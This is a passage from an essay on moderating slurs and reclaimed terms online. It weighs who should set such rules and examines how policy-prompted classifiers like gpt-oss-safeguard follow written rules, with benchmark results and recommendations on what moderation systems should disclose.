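Some forums can reasonably have strict civility rules. A site for young children or a page of condolences might ban any use of "ass", regardless of who writes it. The rule would burden speakers of African American English more, because the word has more uses in their dialect. But they could say the same thing without it, and other users may have come because they wanted a place without swearing. The case for a ban is much weaker on a large social network. People use it for jokes, politics and everyday conversation, and a ban there would make one group's habits the standard for everyone's private talk.

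Even a legitimate civility rule would not excuse the 2019 classifiers, which missed a larger share of offensive tweets in White-aligned English than in African American English. It also would not excuse a system that penalised "She at the library studying", which contains nothing rude. A site that enforces such a rule should also describe the offence accurately. Recording a mourner's message as hate speech because it contains "ass" is a false accusation, while asking the mourner to reword it is a mild correction.

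The n-word is harder to classify because its meaning can depend on who is speaking. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user applies it to a Black user, and how much their relationship should matter. A rule based on the author's race would require the platform to collect or guess that information. Guessing from dialect would wrongly flag Black users who write Standard English and clear white users who imitate AAE. A more workable rule is to leave posts with the "-a" spelling up unless the rest of the post is clearly abusive or someone in the conversation reports it. That leaves some of the work of reporting to the people who are insulted, but they usually know whether the speaker is a friend.

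## Who should make these choices, and how they can be disclosed

Any rule about slurs favours some people over others, so it matters who has the authority to adopt it. Five parties have a plausible claim to that authority: the company that runs the service, the community the rule affects, the individual reader, independent experts and the legislature.

### Five claims to authority

A company has a claim to make these choices because it pays for the service, has to answer for it in court, and can apply one rule to everyone. Meta, for example, writes its own hate-speech policy and keeps separate lists of slurs for different markets. But a company also has a stake in the outcome. Facebook's executives heard warnings about "conservative partners" before they rejected the plan to protect five groups first. Users also had no vote when Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025.

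A community usually knows better than outsiders what its own words mean. On Reddit, volunteer moderators write the rules for their own forums and revise them as members' habits change. Neumann and colleagues worry that a language model could weaken this self-government, because moderators who stop applying a rule no longer see how it works in practice. The main objection to letting communities decide is that they rarely agree, and the people who speak for one may just be those with time to moderate. Groups such as gay men or Arabic speakers also have no membership list, as a forum does, so a global platform first has to decide whom to ask.

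Letting each reader decide avoids that problem. It also fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that tuning Perspective to individuals worked much better than tuning it to demographic groups. The social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to labelling services that other people run, and choose whether to hide, blur or show what those services label. But a personal filter changes only what its owner sees. A woman who hides abusive posts about herself may not find out that one of them contains her home address, and other people can still read it.

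Experts can spend weeks on a case, hear from people on several sides and publish their reasons. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example. Its members are not elected, though, and The Advocate notes that the Board operates independently but gets its money through a trust that Meta created. Meta also does not have to follow the Board's recommendations. The Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) overturned the removal of a post that showed derogatory Arabic words, and recommended that Meta explain how it compiles its slur lists and translate its internal guidance into the dialects its moderators use. Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words in Arabic*, promised an overview of the lists but declined to translate the guidance.

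Of the five, a legislature is the only one voters can remove. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to take down clearly illegal content, and Hartmann and colleagues describe how platforms under this kind of pressure turned to centralised, increasingly automated moderation. Under the law, platforms could be fined for failing to deal with illegal posts but not for removing legal ones, which gave them a reason to delete anything doubtful. A more serious objection is that governments have an interest in silencing their critics.

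### A word that divides its own community

Suppose an organisation for gay people asks a platform to stop flagging "queer". Most of its members use the word with pride, but some older members remember hearing it from people who beat them up and still find it degrading.

If the organisation votes, the older members will be outvoted, as the two Jewish annotators were. If the company decides, it overrides one side or the other, and it probably knows less about the word than either. A legislature is badly placed to help, because a statutory list of acceptable names for groups would soon be out of date. Personal filters seem better because the older members could hide posts containing the word while others kept using it, but those members would also miss the organisation's own announcements, and a filter would not stop another member from insisting on calling them queer.

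In the Arabic case, organisations the Oversight Board consulted, including some that work on LGBTQ rights, told it how hard it is to declare a slur reclaimed and inoffensive for everyone. The Board could still decide the case because it had to judge one post, not the words in general.

Meta's written policy similarly considers how someone uses a word. According to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025), it allows slurs when people use them "self-referentially or in an empowering way". Meta's moderation failed to apply this rule in 2025, when it removed a post in which a drag performer used a slur about themselves. Meta admitted its mistake only after the Oversight Board took up the case. A year later it made the same admission about a post honouring the love stories of older lesbians. In June 2026 the Board ruled on five more posts. According to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context*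 (2026), one showed a Greek drag queen using a slur about themselves to express empowerment. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* discusses another, whose user described a disputed Latin American term as an affectionate greeting for a friend.

The best way to handle the dispute over "queer" is probably to divide the decision among the platform, its forums and its readers. The platform could allow the word by default, individual forums could ban it, and readers could choose to blur it. Calling someone "queer" after they have asked others not to would count as harassment, whoever does it. Allowing the word is the better default because readers can hide a visible post but can't restore a removed one. This is still a compromise, because the older members would have to put up with a platform where the word is normal. It also doesn't help with training data, where readers can't adjust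 the filter and the developer's default is final.

Warnings can make mistakes less harmful under any of these arrangements. In a case about a word with disputed ethnic overtones, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta let users correct a post themselves. It also said Meta should involve people from the country concerned when it adds slurs to its lists and audits them.

### Policy prompts as a form of openness

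People can challenge a rule only if they can read it. Policy prompts seem to make the rule easy to read, because the model receives it as ordinary text.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is one example. The operator gives the model a written policy and the content to judge. The model writes out its reasoning about the policy and then its conclusion, and the operator can read the reasoning and decide what, if anything, to do about the content. A forum owner could add the line "Using 'queer' with pride is not a violation" and have it apply to the next post. Anyone can download the model, so an operator can keep using the same version for years, which Perspective's users could not do.

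Palla and colleagues, who gave "policy as prompt" its name, are more cautious. They identify five difficulties, two of which are technical: turning a policy into a prompt, and the model's sensitivity to format. The other three concern people. Policy writers and engineers start doing each other's jobs without the training for it. When a decision is bad, it is hard to tell whether the wording, the model or the combination caused it. And organisations may come to prefer rules that a model handles well over rules that suit their users. They compare this last risk to the effect of the American Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, whose shared guidelines made local stations more alike.

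They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classify requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists, using the same policies written in several styles. The model was right 78.90% of the time with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% of the time with a concise version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it classified some requests differently depending on the version. A company could therefore switch versions and report nearly the same accuracy while blocking different users' requests.

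#### How faithfully models follow written rules

Publishing a prompt is useful only if the model follows it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. For each one, the model read a policy and had to name every rule the conversation broke. The table shows how often two models named exactly the right rules.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard (larger version) |
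|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| The same structure, with invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If mistakes were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 96.2% of the time would get all 16 right on about 54% of conversations (0.962¹⁶ ≈ 0.54). With 29 rules, the same accuracy would give about 33%, close to GPT-5.5's actual result, so exceptions may have barely reduced its accuracy on each rule. The same calculation gives about 18% for gpt-oss-safeguard on the second kind of policy, but it scored 2%, so exceptions and conditions seem to have caused it real difficulty.

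GPT-5.5 did much better when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already attached, getting 42.3% of the lists right on the second kind of policy. An operator can use it this way but has to run the model many more times. All these figures are rough, for two reasons. Language models also wrote the policies and decided the correct answers, and experts agreed with those answers on just over 90% of the samples they checked. GPT-5.5 is also no longer among the strongest models.

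For moderation, the kinds of mistakes models make matter more than the total number. Zhang and colleagues found that models often reacted to a keyword regardless of who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting it. This is why Perspective flagged people who quoted hate speech to condemn it. Models also applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Permission to use a reclaimed slur is usually this kind of exception.

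Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether models were relying on the rules they were given. They took conversations that broke one rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a guard model designed to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%, apparently because it was flagging much of the content for looking bad in general. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing model and tested only small ones, but any operator can repeat the deletion test in an afternoon.

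*YuFeng-XGuard*, which comes from the developers of a competing product, tests how the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard handles policy changes. On new rules added for an online shop, the model missed 36% of violations, but almost all of its flags were correct. On existing categories that had been widened or narrowed, it caught 95% of violations, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. If an operator narrows a category to protect harmless speech, the model may therefore still flag that speech.

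The model's written reasoning does not prove that it followed the rule. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to a prompt, the models started using the definitions' words in their explanations, but their decisions did not reliably improve. "Reclamatory", which none of the models had used prominently before, became the most distinctive word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. Chance and Chang did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, but its operators have reason to check decisions as well as explanations.

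A policy prompt still has advantages over a rule that exists only in thousands of labels. Users can read it if the operator publishes it, and the operator can change a bad sentence the same day. But neither can tell from the prompt how the model will interpret what it leaves unclear. Two of Wang and Song's models missed attacks on women despite a definition that listed sex, and a reader could not have foreseen this from the definition.

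Operators can reduce the gaps by giving the model earlier decisions as well as rules, much as courts use precedent. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using rules from Reddit and Facebook and two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. For each new post, they added the five most similar past cases. This helped one model, Jev, pick the exact rule a post had broken. The other, Laya, often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling which ones broke the rules. Precedents also change what an operator has to disclose, because the past cases become part of the rule.

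### What a useful disclosure would contain

The table lists seven pieces of information an outsider needs to understand why a classifier flagged a harmless sentence. The second column shows where they appear among the ten requirements that Hartmann and colleagues set for any successor to Perspective. The third covers the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms.

| Item | Closest of the ten requirements | Does the Digital Services Act require it? |
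|---|---|---|
| Category definition | Validity: say what the tool measures and where that stops applying | Yes, platforms must explain their moderation policies in their terms |
| Annotation guidelines or policy prompt | Transparency: open the model, data and annotation scheme to audit | Not specifically |
| Annotator pool | Transparency | Partly: very large platforms describe their moderators' qualifications and languages |
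| Aggregation rule | Legitimacy: define the category with affected communities and preserve disagreement | Not specifically |
| Threshold | None directly, though scores should reflect how far people agree (uncertainty) | Not specifically |
| Error rates by group and language | Multilinguality: report each language separately. Accountability: publish audits and what changed | By language for very large platforms, but not by social group |
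| Version | Reproducibility: record the model and data behind every result | Not specifically |

The three remaining requirements go beyond disclosure. Contextuality means that a tool should take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what came before. Independence means keeping the tool separate from any vendor and from the systems it evaluates. Sustainability means that no single funder can end it. A company could publish all seven items and still shut the service down, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. An alternative is to hand the tool to another organization, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to MLCommons, the consortium behind Llama Guard 3's hazard categories.

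Hartmann and colleagues do not discuss thresholds as a separate requirement, probably because Perspective's customers chose their own. A platform that both scores and removes posts should also disclose its threshold. The public learned of Instagram's lower threshold for the Palestinian territories from a newspaper investigation.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose more than most companies used to publish. They must describe their automated moderation, state its purposes and safeguards, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. They must also tell users whose posts they restrict whether automation played a part. But the breakdown by language covers only the EU's official languages, which excludes Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi, where some of the worst known gaps are. A single figure for English also combines African American English with every other variety,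 so a platform could meet this duty without disclosing the over-flagging of that dialect. These duties don't cover the filtering of AI training data, because it is not moderation of users' posts.

Meta's worldwide enforcement reports for 2026, an example of what a large company publishes in practice, give average precision and estimates of how common violating content is. Meta has also disclosed an aggregation rule, which is that a third reviewer breaks ties. These facts are useful, but readers cannot tell from average precision whether a drag performer or an Arabic speaker is more likely than other users to have a harmless post removed.

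Versions are the easiest item to disclose, but companies often leave them out. Hartmann and colleagues' 2025 audit of commercial services lists no date or version for the models behind Perspective and the services from Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's moderation service offers a single name that always points to the latest model, so its behaviour can change while the name stays the same. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to a prompt and the reason for it, though they worry that documenting every comma would be a burden. An operator could save each version automatically, rerun a fixed set of test posts, and write an explanation only when verdicts change.

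### The case for keeping some of it secret

The most common argument against disclosure is that it helps people evade the rules. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may want to keep their prompts private for this reason. This is a weak argument against publishing definitions, since people cannot follow a rule they have not seen. It is also a weak argument against publishing thresholds, since knowing that a site acts at 0.8 does not help someone who cannot see that their insult scores 0.83. Persistent abusers can find the threshold without disclosure by posting variations until one gets through, but an ordinary user who loses one post has not had that practice.

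The risk of evasion is a better reason to withhold parts of the guidelines or prompt, such as a list of new code words that an extremist group still uses. A platform could show the withheld parts to outside auditors and publish them later. The argument is strongest for filters against biological and chemical weapons, where a single evasion could be disastrous and an attacker might learn from a detailed prompt what the filter overlooks.

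Annotators' privacy is a concern mainly for the third item, and for individual labels if a company releases them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that publishing annotators' traits creates risks for the people they could hurt most. Totals are usually safe, but if a pool contains only one transgender annotator from a small country, a table of traits by country may identify that person. The company can merge small categories in the public version and let auditors see the full records under an agreement. Hartmann and colleagues made a similar compromise with their archive of Perspective's scores, publishing identifiers and scores without the texts.

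Most of the cost of disclosure comes from measuring error rates. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes a random sample of roughly 385 texts. Doing this for eight groups in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 74,000 texts, or 222,000 labels if three people judge each text. At a dollar a label, an invented but plausible price, that is $222,000 for each kind of error. Meta could easily afford this every year, unlike a volunteer forum. The Digital Services Act similarly exempts most small companies from its transparency reports. A small forum can still publish its policy prompt, threshold and model version at almost no cost.
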